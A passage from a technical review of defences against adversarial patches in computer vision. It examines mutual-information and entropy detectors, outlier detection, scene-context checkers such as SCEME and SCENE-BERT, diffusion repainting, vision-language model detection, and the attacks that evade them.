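| Boundary heat map | 93.72% | 23.97% | 80.21% |

An image counts as a false positive when the marked pixels outside any patch exceed a set share of the picture. The blur map contributes most to finding patches, since recall drops by more than 20 points without it. The boundary map mainly reduces false positives. Without it, APEX finds more patches but wrongly marks large areas in almost a quarter of the images, and the object detector performs worse. Cropping improves recall and reduces false positives, though by less than the emphasis on dilution might suggest.

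The pattern was similar for natural-looking patches and for patches aimed at infrared cameras, where even the full system had a false positive rate of 19.46%. The table's first row matches the result for a single attack, Thys and colleagues' patch against Faster R-CNN, so it is probably not an average over several kinds of noise-like patch.

### What the mutual information score measures

Both defences are explained on the grounds that a patch shares little information with its surroundings. A patch should therefore have low mutual information with its neighbours, but the published formulas keep the highest scores.

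PAD scores each window by its average mutual information with its neighbours, and its threshold sets the lower four fifths of the fused map to zero. Jing and colleagues write in the supplement that complex backgrounds have low "semantic independence", which suggests that the map instead gives high values to unrelated regions. Neither the paper nor the supplement describes a step that reverses the scores. Wang and colleagues likewise write that mutual information drops sharply at a patch, but then keep the top 15% of a map that rises with mutual information.

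The software may contain a reversal that the papers leave out, but the entropy weighting in APEX makes sense only without one. Flat walls score low, so they would look like patches if low scores were suspicious, and multiplying the scores of busy areas by up to 1.5 would make the walls stand out even more. If high scores are suspicious, flat walls don't look like patches even before the weighting.

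An invented example shows why high scores might pick out patches after all. Take two windows of 8 × 8 pixels that have nothing to do with each other, and suppose that each contains 64 different grey levels. Pairing the pixels by position gives 64 pairs, and no pair occurs twice. So p(a,b) is 1/64 for each pair that occurs, and p(a) and p(b) are also 1/64. Each pair contributes

(1/64) × log₂ [ (1/64) / (1/64 × 1/64) ] = (1/64) × log₂ 64 = 6/64

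and the 64 pairs together give 6 bits. For two windows of uniform grey, only one pair of levels occurs, its share is 1, and the result is 0 bits. And if two windows are exact copies of each other, each half black and half white, the result is 1 bit. The two unrelated windows get the highest score of all, and the perfectly related copies get a much lower one.

The formula for mutual information is correct, but 64 observations are too few to estimate it well. With 256 grey levels there are 65,536 possible pairs, so a sample this small cannot show which pairs are common. Each observed pair occurs only once, so each level in one window seems to predict its partner in the other perfectly.

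Larger windows reduce the error but don't remove it. Mutual information can also be written as H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B), where the last term is the entropy of the pairs. A window of 50 × 50 pixels gives 2,500 pairs, so their measured entropy cannot exceed log₂ 2,500, or about 11.3 bits. If two unrelated windows each use all 256 levels about equally often, the true entropy of their pairs is nearly 16 bits, and the estimated mutual information would be more than 4 bits when the true value is 0.

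With small windows, then, the estimated score largely follows the entropy of the windows. A noise-like patch scores high because its entropy is high, much as in Jedi. This fits the experiments better than the official explanation does. If PAD flagged the lowest estimates, it would flag clear sky first and often treat noise as normal. Yet in the experiments, mutual information alone raised mAP by about 22 points against a printable patch.

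A later defence, *PatchBlock*, provides similar evidence. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) measured mutual information in windows across an image and found abnormally high values where the windows overlapped a patch.

Some evidence suggests that PAD's score measures more than texture. Jing and colleagues compare PAD's map with an entropy map on pictures such as shelves full of goods. The entropy map highlights much of the background, while PAD's map highlights relatively little of it. If the score measured only texture, the two maps should look more alike. But these are a few selected pictures, and goods on a shelf repeat, so neighbouring windows may be related in a way that is rare in other cluttered scenes.

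One could settle this by shuffling the pixels of one window in each pair and computing the score again. Shuffling destroys any real relation between the windows but preserves their entropy. If the heat map stayed much the same, it would be a map of texture, not of how the windows are related. Subtracting the shuffled score from the original would also remove most of the error. The published equations of PAD and APEX include no such correction. The results show that these systems find noise-like patches, but until someone runs this check, they are weak evidence that the systems work by detecting a lack of relation to the surroundings.

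### Fragments as outliers

Another way to use the image as its own reference is to cut it into fragments and look for any that differ from the others, wherever they are. *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) does this with outlier detection, a form of anomaly detection. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) states the premise that features from a patch deviate from the distribution of the rest of the image, even when the patch looks natural.

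ODDR uses a modified isolation forest, which relies on unusual items being easy to separate from the rest. The algorithm picks a property at random, splits the collection in two at a random value, and repeats this on each part until every item is alone. Suppose five fragments have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 for a property. A random cut between 1 and 100 falls between 4 and 100 about 97% of the time, which isolates the last fragment immediately. Separating the other four takes several more cuts. The forest repeats this process with many random sequences of cuts, and the fragments that need the fewest cuts on average count as outliers.

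The researchers also checked the premise more directly. They measured how far each fragment lies from the overall distribution, taking into account how widely fragments normally vary. The distances formed two separate groups, and the fragments on the patch made up the group with the larger distances.

ODDR breaks each flagged fragment down into simple patterns ordered by importance and drops the least important, keeping between 70% and 90% of the information. Because the fragment isn't blacked out, a wrongly flagged piece of a face or a car stays recognisable. This fits the finding by Bayer and colleagues that patches are much weaker after being compressed and rebuilt.

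Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, *ODDR* reports an average precision of 82.14% on INRIA, compared with 21% for LGS, and 93.54% on the indoor CASIA footage, compared with 84%. But in the same experiment, the defence's recovery rate, which is the share of successful attacks for which it restored the right output, was 61.29% on CASIA and only 43.86% on INRIA.

In their main result, Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues report that ODDR raised classification accuracy on ImageNet from 39.26% to 79.1% under the attack of Brown and colleagues. They list 53.86% for LGS, 60% for a defence called Jujutsu and 64.34% for Jedi. These figures come from different classifiers. ODDR's 79.1% is for ResNet-152, which scores 81.2% on clean images, while the LGS and Jujutsu figures are for the smaller ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, ODDR reached 75.65%, still well ahead of both. The Jedi figure and the 39.26%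 starting point match those in the ImageNet test by Tarchoun and colleagues.

ODDR also worked well against larger patches. As the patch grew from 38 to 50 pixels on a side, the accuracy of the undefended ResNet-152 fell from 39.9% to 4.9%, but with ODDR it stayed at about 80%. On clean images, the defence lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about one percentage point, from 78.4% to 77.3%.

PatchBlock is a faster method similar to ODDR, designed for small devices. It cuts the image into chunks of about 50 pixels on a side and uses mutual information between neighbouring chunks to help find the abnormal ones. Instead of cutting at random, its isolation forest chooses a cut for each property it considers that leaves the two sides far apart relative to the spread within each, so that outliers separate sooner. Because an isolation forest flags unusual values in either direction, it matters less here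 whether a patch has high or low mutual information. PatchBlock then simplifies the flagged chunks much as ODDR does, keeping 85% to 90% of the information.

The attack of Brown and colleagues cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.45% to 3.0%, and PatchBlock, the defence by Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, restored it to 68.65%. ODDR reached about seven points more on the same model. Two earlier defences in the PatchBlock comparison did almost as well as PatchBlock. *Anomaly Unveiled* (2024), by some of the same researchers, reached 67.10%, and simplifying images without outlier detection reached 66.2%. Most of PatchBlock's benefit in this test could therefore come from weakening the patch's pattern rather than finding it. Outlier detection seems to matter more in *ODDR*, where it adds up to 13% to what simplification achieves alone.

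PatchBlock's results for detecting people look even better, but they seem to come from a very small test set. The patch of Thys and colleagues cut YOLOv4's average precision on INRIA from 100% to 14.28%, and PatchBlock raised it to 92.86%. The last two figures are almost exactly 2/14 and 13/14, so a single image could change the score by seven points.

PAD, APEX and PatchBlock each rank the parts of an image and mark the most extreme ones. PAD marks the top fifth of pixels, APEX the top 15% of each crop, and PatchBlock about 1% of chunks. Every image has a most unusual part, so a high rank alone cannot show that a patch is present. PAD and APEX try to discard false candidates by their size and outline, while PatchBlock simplifies whatever it has marked and relies on the damage being small. Ranking can also miss part of a patch, because if patches fill more of the image than the threshold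 allows for, some of their area must fall below it.

### Outliers in the model's response

Defences can also look for signs of a patch in the model, since a patch that overrides everything else in the picture should have an extreme effect there. Some defences, including Jujutsu, use saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influenced the output. As Jing and colleagues describe them, these defences treat the most influential area as the patch and cover it. Another approach, feature norm clipping, limits unusually large values inside the network so that a small region cannot dominate the result.

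In the comparison by Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, Jujutsu reached 60% accuracy and feature norm clipping 59.6%, compared with 68.65% for PatchBlock. The most influential part of an ordinary photograph is often the object itself, so a region's strong influence on the model's output doesn't prove that it is an attack. Jing and colleagues say that saliency maps locate patches less accurately in object detection, where the model has to place boxes as well as choose labels.

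## Can knowledge of scenes show that something does not belong?

LGS, Jedi and PAD measure only pixel values, so they cannot detect that a speed limit sign is out of place at a crossing. Other defences use large collections of photographs to learn what scenes normally contain, then check either the object detector's output or the image itself.

### How SCEME checks a stop sign

Li and colleagues built their defence, SCEME, around Faster R-CNN, an object detector. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that might contain an object, often several for the same object, and then assigns each region a class or labels it background. It describes each region by a list of numbers, the region's features. In the stop-sign example, stickers alter the features so much that the detector classifies the sign as a speed limit sign. SCEME tests whether a real speed limit sign would have these features and these relations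 to the rest of the picture, rather than searching for the stickers themselves.

The relations cover four kinds of context. Overlapping regions on the same sign should get the same label (same-object context). Signs, cars and people tend to appear together at typical sizes and distances (object-object context). Objects also go with certain backgrounds, such as a stop sign with a painted road surface (object-background context). The scene as a whole makes some objects more likely than others (object-scene context). SCEME links every region to every other region and to the whole scene. During training, it learns how much weight to give each link, without anyone labeling the relations in advance.

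Information then travels along the links, a process called message passing. Each region receives a weighted sum of the other regions' features and a separate message from the whole scene. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with a memory, merges each message with the region's own features. Its update gate u, a set of learned values between 0 and 1, controls how much of each old value survives:

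new value = u × old value + (1 − u) × proposed value

Suppose, as an invented example, that one of the sign's features is 0.2 and the message from the crossing leads to a proposed value of 0.8. With u = 0.75 the new value is 0.35, and with u = 0.25 it is 0.65. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old value goes into the proposal. The gates therefore record how strongly the surroundings changed the description of the region, and SCEME keeps them as its measure of context:

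x = [r, γu1, γu2, γr1, γr2]

Here r denotes the region's original features. The four γ terms are the update and reset gates of two GRUs, one for messages from other regions and one for messages from the scene. Li and colleagues call x the context profile.

SCEME uses a separate autoencoder for each class, trained on the profiles of clean regions. It passes a region's profile through the autoencoder for the class the detector reported, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

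To detect hiding attacks, SCEME relies on the background autoencoder, because a region containing a pedestrian should have a different profile from real pavement or sky. This works only if Faster R-CNN still proposes that region. Li and colleagues report that it failed to do so in less than 1% of hiding attacks.

### How much the context adds

Li and colleagues tested SCEME on Pascal VOC, which has 20 object classes, and on COCO, where their autoencoders covered only the classes with the most data. Some attacks faintly changed the object's pixels, while others used visible stickers with smooth, printable patterns, which are closer to adversarial patches. The researchers added these stickers to the image files instead of printing them, so the results leave out the effects of printing, lighting and camera blur. They note that this favours the attacker, who controls exactly how the sticker appears.

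The table gives the ROC-AUC over regions for the sticker attacks. Feature Squeezing, one of the baselines, reduces the image's colours and smooths it, then checks whether the model's output changes. The co-occurrence graph uses only how often classes appear together. It has no statistics for background, so it cannot handle hiding or appearing attacks. The third row is SCEME without the gates.

| Method | VOC altering | VOC hiding | VOC appearing | COCO altering | COCO hiding | COCO appearing |
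|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | 0.779 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.699 | 0.687 | 0.540 |
| Co-occurrence graph | 0.810 | – | – | 0.546 | – | – |
| Region features only | 0.947 | 0.964 | 0.927 | 0.972 | 0.954 | 0.971 |
| SCEME | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.989 |

Most of the performance comes from the region features. For altering attacks on COCO, the gates raised the AUC from 0.972 to 0.989. This means that out of 1,000 random pairs of an attacked and a clean region, SCEME ranked about 11 wrongly with the gates and 28 without them. The gates helped more against faint pixel changes, raising the AUC for altering attacks on COCO from 0.901 to 0.959. For hiding attacks, they never added more than 1.4 points.

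This comparison probably understates the role of context. In a deep network, a region's features depend on a large part of the image, and in deep enough layers on all of it, so they already contain information about the surroundings. These figures therefore don't show how much of the 0.972 comes from the sign and how much from the street.

Other results suggest that relations between objects contribute less than the stop-sign example implies. Against faint altering attacks on COCO, SCEME's AUC was 0.976 on images with one object, 0.891 on images with four and 0.965 on images with six. If other objects supplied most of the evidence, the single-object images should have been the hardest. Same-object context seems to matter more. In the same kind of test, the AUC rose from 0.896 when the detector proposed one to three regions for the attacked object to 0.988 when it proposed nine to twelve.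 For appearing attacks with faint pixel changes on VOC, the AUC rose from 0.748 when the invented object touched no real one to 0.924 when the two overlapped heavily.

Message passing can also make SCEME flag an object that was not attacked. In one photograph, an attack made the detector mislabel a horse, and SCEME flagged the person beside it because the false label had become part of the person's context. Li and colleagues say this rarely happens, since a person's appearance and other relations usually outweigh one mislabelled neighbour. But a system that blanks out whatever SCEME flags could remove the wrong object.

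### Checking the labels alone

*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* describes SCENE-BERT, a later checker from the same group that uses the object detector's output instead of the image's pixels. It turns this output into an artificial sentence in which each word gives an object's class and its place in a 3 × 3 grid over the image. SCENE-BERT hides one word at a time, and a language model trained on such sentences from clean photographs predicts it from the others. Each object's score is the model's confidence in the correct word, and the image's score is the lowest of these.

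SCENE-BERT uses only labels and positions, so it gives a cleaner test of scene knowledge than SCEME does. It also works with any object detector. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, its AUC, calculated over images, was 0.84 for altering attacks and 0.85 for appearing attacks, but 0.55 for hiding attacks, which is barely better than guessing. A COCO photograph contains 7.7 objects on average, and removing one seldom makes the rest look unusual. On VOC, which averages 2.3 objects per image, the AUC for hiding attacks was 0.74.

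SCEME's high scores on hiding attacks therefore depend little on knowledge of what belongs in a scene. They fit better with the simpler explanation that the region still has the features of a person although the detector classifies it as background. This mismatch is useful evidence, but a patch that changed the features more thoroughly might remove it.

SCENE-BERT did worse than SCEME overall, but it caught a mislabelled bird and horse that SCEME missed. The researchers suspect that SCEME's autoencoders had focused on visual features and neglected context.

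Both systems check whether the detector's labels fit the scene, not whether the patch itself does. They could therefore catch a natural-looking patch, such as a floral print that makes the detector report a boat at a crossing. However, they miss even a garish square on a wall if every label remains plausible, so an attacker can avoid detection by choosing a false label that suits the scene, such as "car" for a bus.

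### Attacks that keep the scene consistent

Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, used this idea to choose false labels based on which objects appear together and their usual relative positions and sizes. Their attacks succeeded up to 20 percentage points more often than other methods against object detectors whose internals the attacker could not see. Those detectors did not run a separate consistency check, so the gain came from the context they already use to recognise objects.

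A follow-up, *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022), added an explicit check that passes a list of labels if every pair of them has appeared together in the training photographs. In a street scene with a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign, an attack that changes only the crosswalk's label to "boat" fails the check, because no training photograph contains both a stop sign and a boat. If the attack also changes the stop sign's label to "water", the list becomes person, boat and water, which passes.

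The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the chosen object received the false label and the whole list passed the check. On 500 VOC photographs with two to six objects each, attacks that ignored context succeeded in 34.0% of cases and context-consistent attacks in 92.6%. In these tests, the attacker knew the object detector. Against three detectors that the attacker did not know, attacks that ignored context succeeded in 25.4% to 30.0% of cases and context-consistent attacks in 51.2% to 61.6%.

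The test was fairly favorable to the attacker, who used the same co-occurrence statistics as the defender. The check was also crude, since it ignored position, size and background. Cai and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and suggest that defenders keep updating their data and use richer models of context.

SCEME is one such richer model, but it also proved vulnerable. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), several of whom had worked on SCEME, designed an attack to fool Faster R-CNN while giving every region a context profile that SCEME's autoencoders can reconstruct. They set SCEME's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of clean images, and counted how many of the attacks that fooled Faster R-CNN also escaped SCEME.

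| Attack goal | VOC, SCEME ignored | VOC, SCEME targeted | COCO, SCEME ignored | COCO, SCEME targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering | 19.92% | 90.51% | 11.89% | 83.67% |
| Hiding | 30.14% | 87.20% | 11.19% | 75.52% |
| Appearing | 43.62% | 96.39% | 19.35% | 86.08% |

Attacks designed to evade SCEME fooled the detector less often. On VOC, the share that fooled it fell from 97.02% to 88.63% for altering attacks and from 90.51% to 68.20% for appearing attacks. But the share of altering attacks that both fooled the detector and evaded SCEME rose from about 19% to about 80%. The attacker did not need the defender's own networks. When Yin and colleagues optimised the attack on a substitute system trained on other photographs, 92.34% of the altering attacks that fooled the detector still evaded SCEME.

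Yin and colleagues' examples show how the detected scene can change to support the false label. In one photograph, the attack was supposed to turn a car into a television, and the detector also reported a table where the car park was. In another, the detector reported a bicycle instead of a car, with a person on top of it. The researchers had specified neither the table nor the person; the optimisation produced them because they made the profiles easier to reconstruct. Scenes with more objects were harder to attack, probably because more relations had to stay consistent.

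These attacks all spread faint changes over the whole image, which gives the attacker some influence on every object, whereas a patch has to achieve its effect from one place. Yin and colleagues came closest to testing a patch when they limited the changes to the box around the target object. This lowered the rate at which attacks fooled the detector from 88.63% to 66.74% for altering attacks and from 68.20% to 34.54% for appearing attacks, but hiding attacks still worked in 88.63% of cases. Of the attacks that fooled the detector, between 88.70% and 95.15% escaped detection by SCEME, depending on the goal.

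Confining the attack therefore made it harder to produce a false label but hardly any harder to evade the context check. For attacks that hide an object, as Thys and colleagues did with pedestrians, confinement only slightly reduced the attacker's success at hiding the object and evading the check. A visible patch can change its pixels far more than these faint perturbations do, though usually over a smaller area, so the exact rates may not apply to patches.

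### When the object detector relies on context

A patch can affect distant objects because fast object detectors process the whole image at once and use an object's surroundings to recognise it. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a patch covering less than 6% of the image in the top left corner of VOC photographs, where it touched no object of the class under attack. They designed it to make YOLOv2 miss every object of that class without affecting the detection of other classes.

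For each class, the researchers optimised one patch on half of the suitable photographs and tested it on the other half. They ignored false detections on the patch itself, so any drop in mean average precision (mAP) had to come from missed or mislabelled objects elsewhere. The mAP over the attacked classes fell from 76.85% to 56.24%.

The effect varied greatly by type of object. Average precision fell from 79.25% to 29.66% for aeroplanes and from 87.59% to 42.07% for trains, but only from 75.41% to 65.2% for people, and it barely changed for dining tables. Saha and colleagues call this a blindness attack, which describes the attacker's aim better than the average result. Aeroplanes may have suffered most because they usually appear against the sky or a runway, which makes the background a strong clue to their presence, but the experiment did not test that explanation. On photographs from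 KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, a corner patch reduced average precision from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

In a version of the attack that optimised a patch for each image, the researchers also tried filling the corner with harmless content. The detector's mAP stayed at about 76% with a white square, a square of random noise, or an ordinary object that did not belong in the scene. Something can therefore look out of place without affecting the detector.

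Saha and colleagues then trained YOLOv2 to depend less on context. For each detection, they calculated how strongly every position in an intermediate layer of the network influenced the score, and rescaled these influences β̂ so that they added up to 1. A penalty during training pushed the influence into the detected object's box B:

L = −Σ β̂ᵢⱼ, summed over the positions i, j inside B

L is −0.7 if 70% of the influence comes from inside the box, and −1, its lowest possible value, if all of it does. Training minimises L together with the detector's usual loss, so the network learns to detect a car mostly from the pixels inside its box.

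They compared this with two blunter methods. One trained the detector on photographs with objects pasted in where they did not belong, so that context became a less reliable guide. The other changed the network's later layers so that each position used less of the surrounding image.

| YOLOv2 version | mAP without the patch | mAP with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.85% | 56.24% |
| Penalty on influence from outside the box | 76.09% | 64.84% |
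| Trained with out-of-place objects | 65.67% | 60.35% |
| Narrower view in later layers | 59.55% | 59.57% |

With the narrower view, the corner patch had no effect, but the detector lost 17 points on clean images, so under attack it did only about three points better than the standard version. The penalty was a much better compromise. With it, the detector lost less than one point on clean images, and the loss from the patch fell from about 21 points to 11. The remaining loss shows that image content outside the objects' boxes still affected their detection a good deal.

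This complicates defences like SCEME, which connect regions even more closely to make anomalies stand out. The links that let a defence use a crossing as a reason to doubt a speed limit sign can also let a patch affect regions it doesn't touch. Limiting context prevents this but doesn't protect against a patch on the object itself.

Saha and colleagues also trained a separate network to recognise images that contained their patches, and it was 98.27% accurate. When they optimised the patches to fool this network as well, its accuracy fell to 5.54%. The new patches lacked whatever features the network had learned to detect, but they still reduced the object detector's mAP almost as much, to 57.66%. The researchers suggest training the network and the attack against each other, but did not test this.

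### Repainting the image with a generative model

Scene knowledge can also come from a generative model, which learns to produce realistic pictures. If such a model repaints part of a photograph, a coat should still look much like a coat, but a noise-like patch should be replaced with more ordinary content. A large difference between the original and the repainted version then marks a suspicious region. Unlike SCEME, this approach examines the image and does not depend on the detector's labels.

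*DIFFender* (2023) uses a diffusion model. Such a model learns to reverse a process that gradually covers images in random noise. One step of the process is

xₜ = √αₜ · xₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where xₜ is the image after step t, ε is fresh random noise and αₜ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose α is 0.99 at every step. After 100 steps, the original image has a weight of √(0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 0.61, and the accumulated noise has a weight of about 0.80. The model then removes the noise step by step. Where the noise has destroyed detail, it has to fill in something plausible from what it learned in training.

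The amount of noise is hard to choose. *DIFFender*'s extended version, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), shows that the patch survived at noise ratios of 0.15 and 0.5, while ratios of 0.7 and 0.9 damaged the picture's overall structure. Repainting the whole image once is therefore a poor defence.

DIFFender therefore uses the diffusion model first to locate the patch and then to restore that area. A third component tunes the prompts that steer the model. Separating the steps limits the damage to clean parts of the image, but the model will not repaint a patch that it failed to locate.

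*DIFFender* reports protecting two ImageNet classifiers better than the defences it was compared with, including LGS and Jedi. The paper attributes this to restored content that closely follows the distribution of clean images, and to the randomness of the diffusion process, which makes the defence harder to attack. Defences based on simple image processing, such as JPEG compression and smoothing, lost much of their accuracy when the attacker took them into account.

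Comparing the original image with the repainted one assumes that the model reproduces ordinary content nearly unchanged. It may not do so for street art or an unusual coat if its training data included few similar examples. A patch that looks like a real dog causes the opposite problem, because a model trained on photographs would probably reproduce the dog as ordinary content, leaving little difference to detect.

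### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models answer written questions about images and are trained on far more scenes than VOC or COCO contains. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models can recognise adversarial patches without further training. It combined the models with retrieval, which looks up related examples and includes them in the question.

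The researchers first filled a database with known patches and pieces of photographs with those patches pasted in. To check a new image, the system cuts it into a grid and converts each cell into a list of numbers describing its content. It compares these numbers with the database and retrieves the closest patches, along with attacked images that contain them. The vision-language model receives these examples and the new image, and outputs whether the new image contains an adversarial patch.

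One test used 400 ImageNet pictures, half of them attacked. These are the ranges for the smallest patches, 25 × 25 pixels, over four vision-language models and four classifiers under attack:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Retrieval alone, without a vision-language model | 54.75–59.50% |
| Vision-language model without examples | 48.25–58.75% |
| With two examples | 68.50–87.25% |
| With four examples | 83.00–93.50% |

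If accuracy means the share of correct yes-or-no answers, guessing would give 50%, and the models given no examples did little better. But Kazoom and colleagues list these results beside the ordinary accuracy of the attacked classifiers without explaining how a yes-or-no answer translates into that measure. Under either reading, providing examples improves accuracy by a large amount.

Larger patches were easier to recognise, though not for every model. With 65 × 65 pixel patches and no examples, Qwen2.5-VL reached 91.00% with one of the classifiers, while Gemini 2.0 reached only 60.25%. With four examples, Gemini did best, at 99.25%.

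Results on APRICOT, the collection of photographed printed patches, look similar. For the smallest patch size, Gemini's accuracy rose from 56.24% without examples to 93.92% with four. There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Every APRICOT photograph contains a patch, so if the test used no other images, a model that always reported a patch would score 100%. The results for three of the four models also differ by exactly 2.00 percentage points in all twelve conditions, which is hard to explain if each model's results were counted separately over 873 photographs. In the same table, Kazoom and colleagues list DIFFender's accuracy on these photographs as 65.06% to 70.90%, which is therefore at best a rough guide to how well repainting works on printed patches.

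The benefit of examples suggests that the system mainly recognises resemblance to known attacks, which makes it closer to misuse detection than to a check on what belongs in a scene. Unlike with a trained patch detector, a defender can add a new type of patch to the database without retraining anything. Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a representative collection of patches, which is the usual weakness of misuse detection. Vision-language models have improved considerably since this test, so newer ones may need fewer examples.

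Asking a model what does not belong in a picture would test its scene knowledge more directly. The experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that vision-language models can answer that question well for whole objects, but a pedestrian holding a printed square would not count as out of place in their test. To single out the patch, the model would have to know that this print is unlike the prints people normally carry, which vary greatly.

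## Why is normal image content so hard to define?

Nobody can list all the prints that people normally wear and carry. Scenes also differ from place to place and change over time, real objects appear in combinations that no training photograph shows, and many kinds of object are too rare to learn from. These problems cause different errors, so a defence that handles one may still fail on another.

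### Clothes, stickers and signs

Legitimate image content can be as unrelated to its surroundings as an adversarial patch. People wear clothes printed with checks, slogans or photographs of dogs, vans carry adverts, and road signs collect stickers and graffiti.

Wang and colleagues tested whether clothing affects APEX, their defence that analyses the area around each person. Volunteers wore a printed patch over black, striped or checked clothes instead of the usual white shirt. With APEX running, the attack succeeded in 3.95% of cases on black clothes, 6.28% on stripes and 6.97% on checks. Undefended attacks in the main physical tests succeeded in just under 20% to just under 30% of cases, so Wang and colleagues reasonably call the effect of clothing limited. But the test measured only how often attacks succeeded, not how often APEX would wrongly detect a checked shirt as a patch and paint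 over it when nobody is attacking. Varied clothing should mainly cause this second kind of error.

Defences that learn what each class looks like have a similar problem, because some genuine objects are unusual examples of their class. Li and colleagues tested SCEME, which compares each region with a learned profile of its reported class, on 1,000 attacked stop signs that Faster R-CNN had mislabelled. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean regions, SCEME caught 54% of the signs. To catch 93%, it needed a threshold that flagged 10% of clean regions. At that setting, the 70 or so signs it missed fitted their wrong class better than one in ten clean regions fitted their correct class.

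### Different places, cameras and years

Clear sky and dense forest differ so much in entropy that no single threshold works for both, so Jedi adjusts its threshold to each image. APEX has the same problem with mutual information. According to Wang and colleagues, a fixed threshold causes false alarms in plain regions and misses patches in complex ones.

The best definition of normal also depends on what the camera measures, even for the same scene. APEX worked better on infrared images when its boundary heat map had more weight, and on colour images when its blur heat map did. A thermal camera records temperature, so most printed patterns disappear and warm bodies stand out sharply against cool walls.

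Even a fixed camera records different images as the weather and light change. Wang and colleagues pasted adversarial patches onto pedestrians and other objects in 63,636 street images taken in sun, fog, rain, dusk and night. On average across these conditions, APEX located 71.93% of the patches, PAD 62.19%, Jedi 43.88% and SAC 39.21%. These averages can hide a poor result in one condition, and Wang and colleagues list extremely low light among the conditions in which APEX fails.

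Fashion changes more slowly, but it also makes the data that researchers use to define normal out of date. Many of these defences were tuned or tested on the INRIA pedestrian photographs, which date from 2005, so clean statistics from that collection describe the coats and bags of two decades ago. An operator can update the reference with recent footage, but has to be sure that it contains no patches, or the defence may learn to treat them as normal.

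### Rare combinations and missing examples

Defences that rely on scene knowledge have to judge combinations of objects, and there are far more combinations than objects. COCO's 80 classes form 3,160 possible pairs and 82,160 possible groups of three. Even a very large collection of photographs will contain few or no examples of many of these groups.

The consistency check that Cai and colleagues tested rejected the combination of a stop sign and a boat because no training photograph contained both. But a boat on a trailer waiting at a junction is an ordinary sight near a harbour. The check would raise a false alarm there because it counts any pair missing from the training photographs as abnormal. Accepting unseen pairs would prevent that alarm but would also let more false labels through.

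Unusual scenes also make recognition models less reliable, as Gairola and colleagues found with atypical pairs of objects. A consistency check that uses such a model's labels therefore gets more wrong labels, even without an attack, in the same scenes it is already more likely to flag.

Some classes are too rare for a defence to learn what is normal even for the object alone. Li and colleagues trained SCEME's autoencoders for only 11 of COCO's 80 classes, plus one for background. Ten were the classes with the most context profiles: car, dining table, chair, bowl, giraffe, person, zebra, elephant, cow and cat. They added the stop sign because attacks on it are well known. They trained no autoencoders for buses, bicycles or traffic lights.

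The data is severely imbalanced. COCO contains more than 100,000 labelled people but fewer than 1,000 hair dryers. When Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on COCO for one of their comparisons, balancing the number of samples per class did not solve the problem, because some classes had too few examples.

SCEME's high scores on COCO therefore apply only to attacks whose false label is one of the covered classes. If a patch made the detector report a truck, SCEME would have no truck profile to compare it with. Collecting more photographs would extend the coverage, but rare classes would still gain examples more slowly than common ones.

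### When the whole picture resembles a patch

Abstract paintings are ordinary content that can look like an attack. Wang and colleagues added adversarial patches to 1,529 paintings of people from the PeopleArt dataset, in styles from Impressionism to Mechanistic Cubism. The APEX defense cut the attack success rate from 71.52% to 17.65%. It located 78.41% of the patches, but its false positive rate was 27.52%.

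APEX's recall was only about four points lower on paintings than on photographs with noise-like patches, but false positives were nearly five times as common. The comparison is approximate because Wang and colleagues do not say how large the wrongly marked area had to be for a painting to count as a false positive. All the paintings also contained patches, so the false-positive rate doesn't measure how often APEX would mark a clean painting.

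Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The patterns and irregular brushstrokes in abstract art resemble the textures of most patches. Also, object detectors trained on photographs often fail to recognise painted people, so APEX has fewer boxes to search. Having fewer boxes can explain missed patches but not the extra false positives, since APEX marks nothing outside its boxes. The similar textures must account for most of those false positives.

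APEX's performance also varied by style. It located patches accurately in Divisionist paintings, which build up a scene from small separate strokes of colour, but produced more false positives in Mechanistic Cubism, especially on faces. Wang and colleagues give no rates for each style, so this pattern is only rough. It does fit APEX's design, because blurring merges small strokes into smooth colour but leaves large, hard-edged shapes visible.

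Street scenes can contain the same kinds of pattern as paintings, in murals, album covers on T-shirts and illustrated adverts. These fill only part of the picture, so the false positive rate should be lower than in the painting test. False positives are still the error to expect, because in that test APEX still found most of the patches but also marked a good deal of harmless paint.

### Why a learned probability is not enough

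A defender could train a generative model on clean images and use it to estimate how probable each new image is, instead of choosing a property such as entropy by hand. Unfamiliar content should receive a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this method can fail badly.

They trained Glow, a type of model known as a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A flow converts an image x into a list of numbers z through reversible steps, and training makes these lists resemble random draws from a bell curve. The likelihood follows from

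log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

where the last term corrects for how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around x. The researchers report the results in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

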